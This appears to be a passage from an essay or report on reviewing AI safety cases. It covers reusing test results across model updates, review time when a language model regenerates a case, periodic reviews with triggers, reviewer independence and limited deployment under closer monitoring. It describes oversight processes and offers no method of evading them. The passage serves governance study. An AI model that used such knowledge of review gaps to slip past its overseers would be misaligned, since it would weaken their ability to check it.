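| A score on planted flaws | The reviewers are the same, and the generator makes similar errors |

Test results are the most tempting evidence to reuse, but also some of the riskiest. Barrett and colleagues warn that results for one version of a model don't guarantee the same results for the next, even after a small update. A developer who wants to reuse them needs a separate argument that the update doesn't affect them.

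The time needed to review an updated safety case depends heavily on the kind of generator. Suppose a case has 400 claims and a reviewer needs half an hour for each, or 200 hours in all. If a rule-based generator changes 40 claims after an update and shows that nothing supporting the other 360 has changed, the reviewer needs about 20 hours. If a language model writes the case afresh, every sentence may be different, and the reviewer must spend another 200 hours or guess which differences matter. Developers should therefore have the model edit the text that reviewers last accepted and mark every change.

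Reviewing systems periodically, rather than at each release, may also save time. METR intended its four-company exercise as a periodic review, and it covered the companies' best internal models over one month. This approach suits fast-moving developers, as long as certain events trigger an earlier review. Barrett and colleagues suggest model updates, jumps in capability and changes in how the company uses the system as triggers.

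Reviewers could also start sooner. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should grow with the system from the beginning of development, which would let embedded reviewers finish their hazard analysis while the model is still in training. But reviewers who share an office with developers for years become friends with them, which was one of Gyges's complaints. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and rotating reviewers would help too.

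A company that can't wait for a full review can make a smaller claim. It might release the model to fewer people, with fewer tools and closer monitoring, and ask reviewers to examine an argument for that limited use first. Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, and a claim covering only one team would have avoided that ambiguity.
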